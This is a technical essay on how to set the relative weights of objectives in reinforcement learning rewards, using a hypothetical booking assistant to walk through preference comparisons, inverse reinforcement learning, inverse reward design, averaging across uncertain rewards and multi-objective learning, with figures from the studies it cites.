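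Even the better predictions weren't very good. Guessing at random among the slider's 21 positions would score about −30.4, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Only the slider with information-gain questions beat that score, and only slightly. People's slider positions were also very noisy, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers take as a sign that their model may be inaccurate. For the booking assistant, the three-way format seems a sensible default, but the slider is worth the extra effort when each participant can answer only a few questions.

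### Choices that the metrics can't explain

People may base their choices on things the designer didn't measure. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that five volunteers who compared clips of robots often preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. Similarly, if the slower bookings happen to come with friendlier messages, managers may choose them for the messages, and the estimated λ will be too low.

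The volunteers could also see each clip's score, which they were meant to use when they couldn't decide. A booking designer should avoid showing managers R, because if they use it to break ties, those choices will reflect the λ that the designer already used to calculate it.

Preferences may also not be additive. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* describes a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. No pair of scaling factors can fit these preferences, though an interaction term could. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that several assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model often fail in practice, including the assumptions that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter who gives the answer.

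The designer can find such problems by holding back some of the comparisons and checking the model's predictions against them. Among pairs where the model gives one option an 80% chance, people should choose that option about 80% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of test for language models, along with checking the behaviour that results from training, because the raw score of a learned reward has no absolute meaning.

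Reward models for language models typically use the same formula, with a neural network in place of w·Φ. The network reads the whole answer and produces one score, so there is no λ to inspect. A designer who wants explicit factors can instead measure named attributes of each answer and run the regression on those. If the coefficients are 0.8 per point of accuracy and −0.002 per token, one point of accuracy offsets the penalty for 400 tokens. If raters favour long answers because they look thorough, the coefficient on tokens will be positive, and training on it would reward length for its own sake. The designer can at least see this coefficient before training starts.

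### Customers who want different things

So far a single manager has answered every question. If customers answer instead, they may disagree because their exchange rates differ rather than because they make mistakes. Suppose half are holidaymakers with λ = 0.05 and half are business travellers with λ = 0.5. At the average, λ = 0.275, B has the highest reward. But holidaymakers prefer A, which is worth 3.9 to them, to B, which is worth 3.7. Business travellers prefer C, which is worth 1.5 to them, to B, which is worth 1.0.

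A regression on everyone's answers hides the disagreement between customers. If β is 4 for every customer, customers overall choose B over A 65% of the time and B over C 54% of the time. Solving the same two equations as before gives λ = 0.25 and β = 0.66. The designer would conclude that customers are fairly patient and very inconsistent, when each customer is quite consistent but different customers want opposite things. To notice this, the designer has to ask each customer more than one question and record who gave which answer.

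One solution is to estimate separate factors for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to every user's comparisons. This method assumes nothing about what users have in common, but each person has to answer enough questions to determine their own λ, and most customers of a booking service won't answer that many.

If the designer already knows which groups matter, estimating one set of factors for each group takes fewer answers per person. Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, did this for visitors to an archaeological museum, though they used logs of what people looked at rather than comparisons. They had 1,135 sessions by children and 3,559 by adults. Exhibits about the army had a higher weight than those about trade for adults, and a lower one for children. The order of the weights is easier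 to interpret than their size, because a group's weights may all be larger if its behaviour is more consistent. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and age may not be the division that matters most, since business travellers and holidaymakers, for example, can be the same age.

A mixture model can find the groups from the answers. The designer assumes a small number of types, each with its own λ, and estimates the types and their shares together. The model then gives the probability that a customer belongs to each type. With the two types above, a customer who chooses C over B has a 96% probability of being a business traveller, and one who chooses A over B is almost certainly a holidaymaker. Real customers rarely divide so neatly, and the designer has to decide how many types to allow. If each customer answers only one question, it's also hard to distinguish two types from one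 type that makes many mistakes.

The assistant can use the same calculation to personalise its behaviour. It starts with each type's share of the population as the probability that a customer is of that type, updates these probabilities whenever the customer makes a choice, and picks the behaviour with the highest expected reward. It picks B for a new customer who is equally likely to be of either type, and usually switches to A or C after the customer makes a single choice. The assistant should remain somewhat uncertain about the customer's type, because someone who travels for work in March may book a family holiday in July.

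If the company can offer only one behaviour, it has to decide whose preferences count for more. Averaging the two values of λ treats a rating point as equally valuable to both groups. Comparisons can't establish this, because they reveal each customer's exchange rate but not the overall size of their reward. A company that earns more from business travellers might give their answers more weight, and with enough weight C would win.

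## Inferring the scaling factors from demonstrations and from designers' reward functions

Surveys and comparisons take up people's time, but a company may already have other evidence about λ, such as recordings of skilled clerks booking trips or the reward functions that engineers wrote for earlier versions of the assistant. Neither gives the right exchange rate directly, but a designer can estimate it from them because both came from people trying to get the task done well.

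### Matching what a demonstrator achieves

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for additive rewards. Their main example was driving, which involves trade-offs between many things, such as following distance, speed and choice of lane. Both could drive, but they doubted they could write down the weights for these trade-offs.

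Their method uses the average total of each metric under a policy. For a clerk who always follows B, these averages are 4.0 points and 6 minutes. Since the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's average reward depends only on these averages and the scaling factors. An assistant that reproduces the clerk's averages therefore earns the same average reward as the clerk, whatever the clerk's λ is.

The algorithm finds such a policy in rounds. Each round, it finds the scaling factors, within a size limit, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy using the reward with those factors. It stops when no factors within the limit give the demonstrator more than a tiny advantage.

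Suppose the algorithm has already tried A and C. The clerk always chooses B, which puts λ between 0.083 and 0.333, as before. B's margin over the other two is widest at λ = 0.167, where it leads each of them by half a rating point. An assistant trained with this λ follows B, so the algorithm stops. The value 0.167 comes from the widest-margin rule, and the clerk's bookings fit 0.1 or 0.3 equally well.

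Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. They tested it in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated every style. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the learned weight was −0.077 for a collision and 0.032 for being in the right-hand lane. If these weights were exchange rates, about two and a half moments in the right-hand lane would make up for one moment of crashing. The learned policy still almost never crashed, so the weights were good enough for imitation, but they don't reliably measure how much one feature is worth in terms of the other.

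A designer can copy the clerk without knowing λ, but λ matters when the assistant will face requests that the clerk never handled, because values between 0.083 and 0.333 can then lead to different bookings. This range assumes that the clerk had the same options as the assistant. If a human needs 20 minutes for a booking as thorough as A, the clerk's choice of B over A shows only that λ is above 0.036.

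### Demonstrators who vary their behaviour

Real clerks don't always do the same thing, and no single λ makes a mixture of A, B and C optimal. Setting both scaling factors to zero does, since every behaviour then earns the same reward, but this explanation is useless. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by assuming that people choose better trajectories more often:

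chance of a trajectory = exp(w·Φ) / (sum of exp(w·Φ) over all trajectories)

This model extends the one for pairwise comparisons to every trajectory the person could have chosen. To fit it, we adjust the scaling factors until the model's average for each metric equals the average in the demonstrations. Of all the distributions with those averages, the fitted one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond what the averages require.

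If the clerk follows B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the best fit is λ = 0.167. If the clerk instead follows A 20% of the time and B 70%, λ drops to 0.144, because the clerk now errs more often by following A, which is slower than B. The clerk's departures from B narrow down λ, as inconsistent answers did in the comparisons.

Pooling demonstrations from different groups can give factors with the wrong signs. Suppose half the clerks serve holidaymakers and mostly follow A, while the other half serve business travellers and mostly follow C. Together they follow A 45% of the time, B 10% and C 45%. The best fit then has a factor of −3.0 on satisfaction and +0.5 on minutes, so it rewards low ratings and long waits. The ratio between the two is still 0.167, which looks sensible, so a designer who pools demonstrations should check the signs as well as the ratio, or fit each group separately.

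The model also has to assign probabilities to whole trajectories rather than one step at a time. Suppose a clerk first either books the first offer (C) or asks questions, and after asking questions either stops (B) or continues (A). If all three behaviours are equally good, a step-by-step model gives C a probability of one half and A and B a quarter each. When a clerk picks each behaviour a third of the time, C is rarer than this model predicts, so the fit wrongly indicates patience, with a λ of 0.083. The trajectory model correctly shows no preference among the three.

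Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. To make the learned penalties readable, they set the penalty for a mile of interstate to about 55 seconds, the time it takes to drive it at 65 miles per hour, and expressed every other penalty in seconds. Each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds to the penalties for its other features, which counted against routes made up of many short roads.

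On 7,403 trips held out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. This suggests that the drivers cared about more than speed, although the test measured how well the model predicted routes, not whether each cost was correct.

Even an accurate model of behaviour may reflect the wrong preferences. If clerks earn a bonus for every booking, their recordings will show how much a minute is worth to someone on that bonus, but the company might want its assistant to be more patient. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) lists as one of the method's limits that the inferred intent may not be an acceptable goal.

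### Treating written factors as evidence

Because engineers usually tune scaling factors by trial and error, the final numbers show which behaviour they approved of in the environments they tested, and little else. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this observation into a method. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one:

chance of writing w̃ when the intended factors are w ∝ exp(β · w·Φ(w̃))

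Here w̃ is the list of factors the designer wrote, and Φ(w̃) is the average total of each metric when an agent trained on w̃ acts in the designer's test environment. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the chances must be rescaled to sum to 1 over all the rewards the designer could have written. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer with a high β nearly always writes factors that lead to behaviour they approve of.

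Suppose an engineer tested the assistant on ordinary requests, where the options are A, B and C, and wrote λ = 0.15. Assume that the intended λ is initially equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.40, that the engineer could have written any of these four values, and that β is 4. The posterior probabilities of these values are then about 18%, 33%, 32% and 18%. They would be the same if the engineer had written 0.25, because both 0.15 and 0.25 select B.

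The difference shows up on new requests. For a trip with several stops, the assistant might have to choose between a 4.5-point booking that takes 18 minutes and a 2.5-point booking that takes 8. These tie at λ = 0.2, so an assistant that takes the written 0.15 literally picks the slower one. Under the posterior, there is about a 50% chance that the engineer would want the slower booking.

The problem is worse for a metric that never varied during testing. If every test request was for a domestic trip, factors of 0 and −5 on needing a transit visa would have produced identical bookings, so the written 0 is no evidence of how much customers mind applying for visas.

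Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulated world with this flaw. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tests it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot then enters maps where about 5% of the squares are lava. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive through the lava. If it instead infers a posterior over rewards, those with a heavy penalty on lava explain the designer's choice equally well, so a cautious planner drives around the lava. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

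The calculation takes a lot of computation because, in principle, it requires training an agent on every reward the designer could have written. A faster approximation is to train one agent on the written reward, treat its behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run inverse reinforcement learning on them. The experiments used computer-generated rewards rather than rewards written by people. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, which would be false for an engineer who consistently forgets about waiting time.

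### A separate reward for each environment

If the factors a designer writes are only evidence about the intended ones, the designer doesn't have to find one set that works in every environment. Ratner and colleagues let people tune a separate reward for each environment, then infer a common reward by multiplying the likelihoods of the separate ones.

| Request | What the designer wants | Values of λ that produce it | λ the designer writes |
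|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | B | 0.083 to 0.333 | 0.15 |
| Commuter route | 3.8 points in 3 minutes, not 4.1 points in 6 | above 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Several stops | 4.5 points in 18 minutes, not 2.5 points in 8 | below 0.2 | 0.03 |

Every λ between 0.1 and 0.2 produces the right behaviour for all three requests, and the posterior concentrates in this range. The written values look very inconsistent, and their average, 0.36, gives the wrong behaviour for two of the requests. The designer could find each written value in a single attempt because almost any number would work.

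Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people who tuned rewards for navigating five grid maps with different types of terrain. Each participant saw the route they were supposed to produce and moved sliders until the robot followed it. They did this once for each map and once for all five together. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new maps.

Tuning the maps separately led to lower regret (F(1,30) = 10.32, p < .01) and took less time (F(1,30) = 4.61, p = .04) than tuning them all at once. A larger F means that the difference between the methods is larger relative to the random variation in the data, so the evidence was stronger for regret than for time. Participants' average rating for speed and ease was 5.49 for separate tuning and 2.35 for tuning all the maps at once. To check whether part of the benefit came from the statistical inference, the researchers also applied it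 to the rewards people had tuned for all the maps at once. Separate tuning still had lower regret.

In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The results were similar. Averaged over both studies, separate tuning took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret.

Further experiments on the grid maps showed when the advantage shrinks:

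- When very few rewards produced the desired route on each map, the reduction in regret was smaller and no longer statistically significant, because each map was then hard to tune on its own.
- With five types of terrain in total, separate tuning helped most when each map contained three or four of them. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial under either method. With all five, people had to consider every weight on every map anyway.
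- With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the saving in time wasn't significant, although regret was still lower.

Maps that are hard to tune are also useful, because success on them gives more information about the reward. If only values of λ between 0.14 and 0.16 gave the right booking for a request, tuning would take longer but would nearly determine λ. A designer could therefore start with easy requests and add a few that distinguish between the values that remain possible.

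The studies show that people can tune a reward more easily in pieces. They don't show that people can decide what they want in each piece, because the participants were copying a route that the researchers had computed from a known reward. That decision is the hard part for the booking assistant, where someone would have to decide whether a customer with several stops should wait 18 minutes.

### Sources that contradict each other

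A company's different kinds of evidence may conflict. Suppose customers say in a survey that they hardly mind waiting, which suggests a λ of 0.04, but they often abandon slow conversations, which suggests 0.4. If the designer describes each estimate by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 and multiplies the two, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, the resulting curve is centred on 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The designer is then more certain than before about a value that is very unlikely according to either source.

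Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the methods for inferring her preferences gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the data doesn't show which. They therefore recommend falling back on a broader distribution that keeps both possibilities open until more evidence arrives.

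How broad the distribution over scaling factors should be depends on what the designer thinks went wrong. If one source may be right about some metrics and the other about the rest, the distribution should include every combination of their factors. If the right exchange rates may lie between those of the two sources, it should include the rates in between. But a broader distribution is less informative, and the assistant shouldn't be left unsure whether to ask for the customer's passport details when both sources favour asking.

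Multitask Inverse Reward Design combines two reward functions using the behaviour they produce instead of averaging their scaling factors. It simulates a batch of trajectories, some from an agent trained on each reward, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the batch. Repeating this with different proportions of trajectories from the two agents produces a distribution over rewards. Following any reward in this distribution provably does no worse on average, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards.

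That guarantee covers only the environment used in the simulation. For the booking assistant, λ = 0.04 leads mostly to A and λ = 0.4 mostly to C. An even batch therefore resembles the pooled clerks from earlier, and the reward inferred from it again has both signs reversed. Among A, B and C, this does no more harm than the theorem allows, but on a new route such a reward could favour long waits. Krasheninnikov and colleagues caution that reproducing the right behaviour isn't enough when the reward has to work in a new environment. With only two candidate values of λ, giving each a probability of one half is simpler and safer.

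### An average that depends on the unit

The designer now believes that λ is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.4. The obvious way for the assistant to choose is to maximise the average reward, as Ratner and colleagues do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the same as acting on the average of the scaling factors. The average λ is 0.22, so the assistant chooses B.

But the designer could just as well have measured reward in minutes. Dividing R by λ gives satisfaction/λ − minutes, which ranks the three behaviours in the same order as R does for any given λ. A rating point is worth 25 minutes if λ is 0.04 and 2.5 minutes if λ is 0.4. The average is 13.75 minutes, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.073 and selects A.

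| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rating points, λ = 0.04 | 4.02 | 3.76 | 2.88 |
| In rating points, λ = 0.4 | −0.30 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Average in rating points | 1.86 | **2.68** | 2.34 |
| In minutes, λ = 0.04 | 100.5 | 94.0 | 72.0 |
| In minutes, λ = 0.4 | −0.75 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average in minutes | **49.9** | 49.0 | 38.3 |

Both calculations are correct. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant is harmless when there is only one reward, but here converting rating points to minutes multiplies the candidate for patient customers by 25 and the one for impatient customers by 2.5. In minutes, the gap between A and B is 6.5 if customers are patient and 4.75 if they aren't, so the patient case determines the choice. In rating points, the gaps are 0.26 and 1.9, so the impatient case determines it.

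In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, theaveraging method can change an assistant's choice from the cheapest flight to the most expensive. The assistant must choose among flights that cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Alice asked for the shortest flight, which they represent by a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past choices favoured cheap flights, which they represent by a penalty of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. Averaging the two values of an hour in dollars gives $4.56 and selects the $9 flight. Averaging the two values of a dollar in hours gives 4.56 hours and selects the $1 flight. Averaging the penalties themselves gives equal weights and selects the $2 flight. They don't recommend any of these averages, and suggest that the assistant ask Alice.

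### Fixing a scale, acting cautiously or asking

One remedy is for the company to decide which quantity has the same value in every case. If it knows that a rating point is worth $10 in repeat custom and is unsure only about the cost of waiting, it should average in rating points and use 0.22. If it knows what a minute of waiting costs but not what a rating point is worth, it should average in minutes and use 0.073. If it knows neither, it can judge directly whether choosing wrongly would be worse with patient customers or with impatient ones.

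Researchers often fix the scale by a mathematical convention instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, assumes that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. Such conventions make the average well defined but not necessarily correct. If the designer rescales each candidate's factors so that their sizes add up to 1, the average gives λ = 0.193 and selects B when the log is in minutes. When the log is in hours, the average gives the equivalent of 0.0831 per minute, which is just low enough to select A.

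Acting cautiously doesn't avoid the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot maximise its reward under the worst of the sampled factors. For the booking assistant, the worst scores in rating points are −0.3 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.8 for C, so it would choose C. But the worst case depends on what counts as zero. If the designer scores each behaviour by its gain over B, the worst results are −1.9 for A, 0 for B and −0.88 for C, so the assistant stays with B. If the designer scores gains over A instead, it stays with A. In general, a worst-case planner stays with the reference behaviour unless some alternative is better under every candidate.

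This is useful if the company already knows the reference is acceptable. In the lava experiments, the best reference was the average behaviour in the test environment, though the researchers expect the right choice to vary by case. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava.

A less extreme version, used in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), balances the average reward against the average over the worst few per cent of cases and lets the user choose the balance. It needs a starting distribution over rewards. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), this can come from demonstrations, comparisons or a written reward. The designer still has to fix a scale, because picking out the worst cases means comparing rewards across different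 values of λ.

Of these remedies, only asking reduces the uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare candidate reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. For the booking assistant, a choice between A and C would distinguish 0.04 from 0.4 almost perfectly. If the customer's answer is reliable, asking raises the average reward from 2.68 to 2.91 rating points before counting the time it takes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than about a minute. When the reward is measured in minutes instead, that limit rises to about 2.6 minutes. The choice between A and B depends on which scale is used, but a 30-second question is worthwhile on either.

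The assistant can start work before it asks a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulated a cook that was unsure whether to make cake or toast. Both start with dough, so the best plan was to make the dough and then wait. Their method usually did this, though it sometimes did nothing. Similarly, a booking assistant could find a first offer in three minutes, show it to the customer without booking it, and ask whether to keep looking.

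## Choosing weights by training policies, or setting a target instead

A designer who can't get a reliable λ from people can train the assistant under several values, compare the satisfaction and minutes each one leads to, and pick the best result. This takes more computing than a survey, but people judge finished behaviour instead of an exchange rate.

For the booking assistant, the designer could start with two extreme runs. With λ = 0 the assistant learns A, and with a very large λ it learns C. A and C earn the same reward at λ = 0.167, so the designer trains there next and finds B, which earns more than either. A and B tie at 0.083, and B and C tie at 0.333. If runs at those two values find no better policy, the designer can stop after five runs, because no other λ can make a different policy best, provided that training always finds the best policy for its reward.

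The designer then plots the three results and asks the company to choose. If the company picks B, it has still accepted a λ between 0.083 and 0.333, so the search doesn't avoid the trade-off.

### One agent for every weight

Training a new agent for each weight takes a lot of work, especially if the agent learns by talking to people. Ultes and colleagues avoided this with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to act on many weights. By default, their dialogue agents earned 20 for a success and lost 1 per turn. The multi-objective agent received the weights as an extra input. Before each training dialogue, the software drew weights at random and used them to score the dialogue. What the agent learned under one set of weights also helped it under similar ones, and the researchers could test it under any weights without further training.

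They trained the agent on 3,000 simulated dialogues in each of six domains and tested nine weights on success, from 0.1 to 0.9. If each turn earns a reward of −1, a weight of w corresponds to a success reward of 20·w/(1 − w), so the success rewards tested ranged from about 2 to 180. The success rate rose with the weight and then levelled off. They picked a weight by hand near the start of this plateau, but not right at its edge, in case the curves were slightly wrong. They then trained an ordinary agent on 4,000 dialogues with the corresponding reward and compared it with one trained on the default reward.

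| Domain | Chosen success reward | Success rate, default → chosen | Turns, default → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 |
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 |

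To check the curves, the researchers also trained a separate agent for each of the nine weights, which took 9,000 dialogues per domain. The separate agents gave similar curves everywhere except Cambridge restaurants, where the researchers had chosen too low a weight from the shared agent's curve. They suggest that a minimum weight on success would have prevented this.

Raising the success reward did more than trade extra turns for more success. Under the default reward, the laptop agent trained on that reward scores 20·0.446 − 7.5 = 1.4, while the one trained with a success reward of 47 scores 20·0.546 − 8.7 = 2.2. If training had found the best policy for the default reward, no other agent could have scored higher on it, so the higher success reward must have helped the agent learn. Ignoring discounting, the agent trained with the higher success reward also scores better under the default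 reward in all five domains where the researchers raised it, though only barely for San Francisco restaurants. A designer who runs such a search should therefore score every trained agent under every candidate reward, because the best agent for a given λ may have been trained on a different λ.

### Blending success with satisfaction

Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, used the same method to combine success with an estimate of how well the conversation went:

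R = w·20·success + (1 − w)·5·(quality − 1) − turns

A classifier estimates quality on a scale from 1 to 5. It was trained on experts' ratings of 200 conversations with a bus information service in Pittsburgh. Multiplying the quality score by 5 widens its range from 4 points to 20, the same as the reward for success.

In simulated dialogues about Cambridge restaurants, raising w from 0 to 1 increased the success rate from 78% to 90% and lowered average quality from 2.58 to 1.96. The researchers chose w = 0.6 as a compromise, with 88% success and a quality of 2.34. At this weight, a success is worth 12 turns and a quality point is worth 2. A success therefore counts as much as six quality points, but the quality scale spans only four, so any success scores above any failure of the same length, which a reader probably wouldn't expect from the weights 0.6 and 0.4 alone.

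Ultes and Maier also compared the agents' behavior by presenting them with 252 artificial situations and recording each choice. The agents more often confirmed what the user had said when quality had a high weight, and tended to ask for new information in the same situations when success did. The same kind of check would help the booking designer, because two assistants with similar averages can still treat customers differently.

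They tried a second reward, which pays for quality only if the dialogue succeeds:

R = success·(w·20 + (1 − w)·5·(quality − 1)) − turns

At w = 0.6 the success rate was again 88%, but quality was higher, at 2.54. The researchers suggest that ignoring quality in failed dialogues removes noise from training. But the two formulas are identical when w is 1, and quality still differed there, at 1.96 for the original reward and 2.31 for the new one. That gap is larger than the one at w = 0.6, so the new formula may not be the reason for the improvement.

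Chance could explain much of the difference in quality between weights. The researchers trained five agents on the second reward, and at w = 0.6 their quality scores ranged from 2.2 to 2.9. The five-agent average varied only between 2.28 and 2.79 as w went from 0 to 1. A designer who trains once per weight could easily mistake a lucky run for a better weight. The quality scores also come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so they don't show whether real users would have been happier.

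### How wide the working range is

A search needs few training runs if a wide range of weights works. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tested this for simulated human arms, where training a single policy can take 12 to 72 hours. They trained 517 policies. The reward consisted of a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the finger's distance from the target and a penalty for muscular effort.

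In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate, although learning took 24 million steps at a weight of 100 and 12 million at a weight of 8. At a weight of 0.25, the finger usually reached the button but didn't press it properly. The results were more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. When that weight was above 10, the arm couldn't complete the task under three of the four ways of measuring effort, and sometimes it didn't move at all. Selder and colleagues therefore advise leaving effort out at first and adding it only if the movements are unstable.

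The right bonus also depends on how often the agent can collect it. In another task, the arm followed a moving target and earned the bonus at every moment its finger was inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the tracking worse. The researchers think this is because the bonus adds up over the trajectory. A booking designer would face the same issue with a politeness reward, which counts once if it is given at the end but twenty times if it is given for each of twenty messages.

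No weight can make up for a missing subreward. In the same group's earlier study of the button task, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), agents without the distance penalty never succeeded more than 25% of the time, and raising the bonus from 1 to 8 or 50 made no difference.

The highest bonus weight that worked was 200 times the lowest. The range is this wide because the bonus and the distance penalty both serve the goal of pressing the button. Satisfaction and minutes conflict, so the booking designer has a much narrower range of weights to choose from, and B wins only over a fourfold range of λ.

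### Weights that suit only one algorithm

Most designers search less systematically. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way may choose reward values that suit one learning algorithm but fail with others, which the paper calls overfitting.

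They tested this with a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward, agents spent about seven times as many steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8 as when it was 0.99. Some disagreement is expected when the discount factor changes, because that can change which policy is best. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy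 is best, yet changing it still gave a correlation of only 0.11.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to design a reward for the game. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, because a reward that suits the expert's own algorithm can still do worse than a discarded one with one of the other two. Even so, the result gives the booking designer a reason to repeat the search after changing the algorithm.

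In 53% of cases, the best policy for the experts' final reward also didn't do the task properly in every layout. Most experts had made a more basic mistake by rating how good each situation was on its own and forgetting that the agent adds up the ratings. One of them gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay by the water and drink forever. A booking designer would make the same mistake by awarding 0.3 points for every minute the customer stays calm, since the longest conversation would earn the most.

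### A behaviour that no λ selects

Even a perfect search over λ can miss a behaviour the company would want. Suppose the assistant can also follow D, which earns a satisfaction of 3.3 in 4.5 minutes. D beats B only if λ is above 0.467 and beats C only if λ is below 0.2, so no λ gives D the highest reward. Yet no other behaviour is at least as good on both metrics, because A and B take longer and C has a lower rating. If we consider only single behaviours, D is therefore on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one metric without loss on the other.

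D is no longer on the front once the assistant can mix behaviours. If it flips a coin for each customer to choose between B and C, satisfaction averages 3.5 and time averages 4.5 minutes. D takes the same time but gives lower satisfaction, so a company that cares only about averages loses nothing by ignoring it.

But some companies care about each booking. If every booking has to be finished within five minutes, only C and D qualify, and D has the higher rating. A company might also object to giving one customer a 4-point booking and the next a 3-point one because of a coin flip.

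A rule that isn't a weighted sum can select D. For example, the designer could measure how far each behaviour falls short of the best rating, 4.5, and the best time, 3 minutes, and penalise only the larger shortfall:

penalty = the larger of (4.5 − satisfaction) and 0.5·(minutes − 3)

The penalty is 4.5 for A, 1.5 for both B and C, and 1.2 for D, so D wins. If the designer applies the rule to each booking, the coin flip between B and C has an average penalty of 1.5. If the designer applies it to the averages instead, the penalty is 1.0 and the coin flip beats D. The designer therefore has to specify which calculation a rule like this uses, whereas a weighted sum gives the same result either way.

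Such rules are also harder to train with, because the penalty can't be applied until the end of the conversation. Ultes and colleagues used a weighted sum for a similar reason. Their algorithm builds up the total reward one step at a time, so combining the subrewards at each step and adding up the results must give the same number as combining each subreward's total.

### Whether one number is enough

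Researchers disagree about whether this limitation is a reason to avoid using a single number, or scalar, as the reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. A critical reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), quotes their claim that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues see multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and prefer the more general method of maximising one cumulative reward.

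Advocates of multi-objective learning answer that a vector with one reward for each objective is more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can't select behaviours like D, and that an agent trained on a scalar has to learn again whenever people's priorities change.

Defenders of scalar rewards have a good reply to the point about D. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, asked whether multi-objective methods are simply single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. They are for rules that apply to each booking, because the software can calculate the larger shortfall at the end of the conversation and give it to the agent as one number. D can therefore be reached with a scalar reward, though not with a weighted sum of satisfaction and minutes. The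 reply doesn't work for a designer who refuses to trade injuries for any number of minutes.

The point about changing priorities is stronger. Suppose an agent has learned only that A, B and C earn 2.1, 2.8 and 2.4 when λ is 0.2. If the company raises λ to 0.4, the agent can't tell which behaviour is now best, because it can't separate the ratings from the minutes. An agent that stored the two separately could work out the new rewards as −0.3, 1.6 and 1.8 and switch to C immediately. The same commenter gave this as one of two real advantages of a vector, the other being that people can inspect it.

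Both sides still need an exchange rate. Smith and colleagues, who favour the multi-objective approach, list calibration among its open problems and write that "setting some kind of relative scale between objectives is unavoidable". The penalty that selected D includes such a scale, the factor of 0.5, and would have selected B if the factor had been 0.3.

### Setting a limit instead of λ

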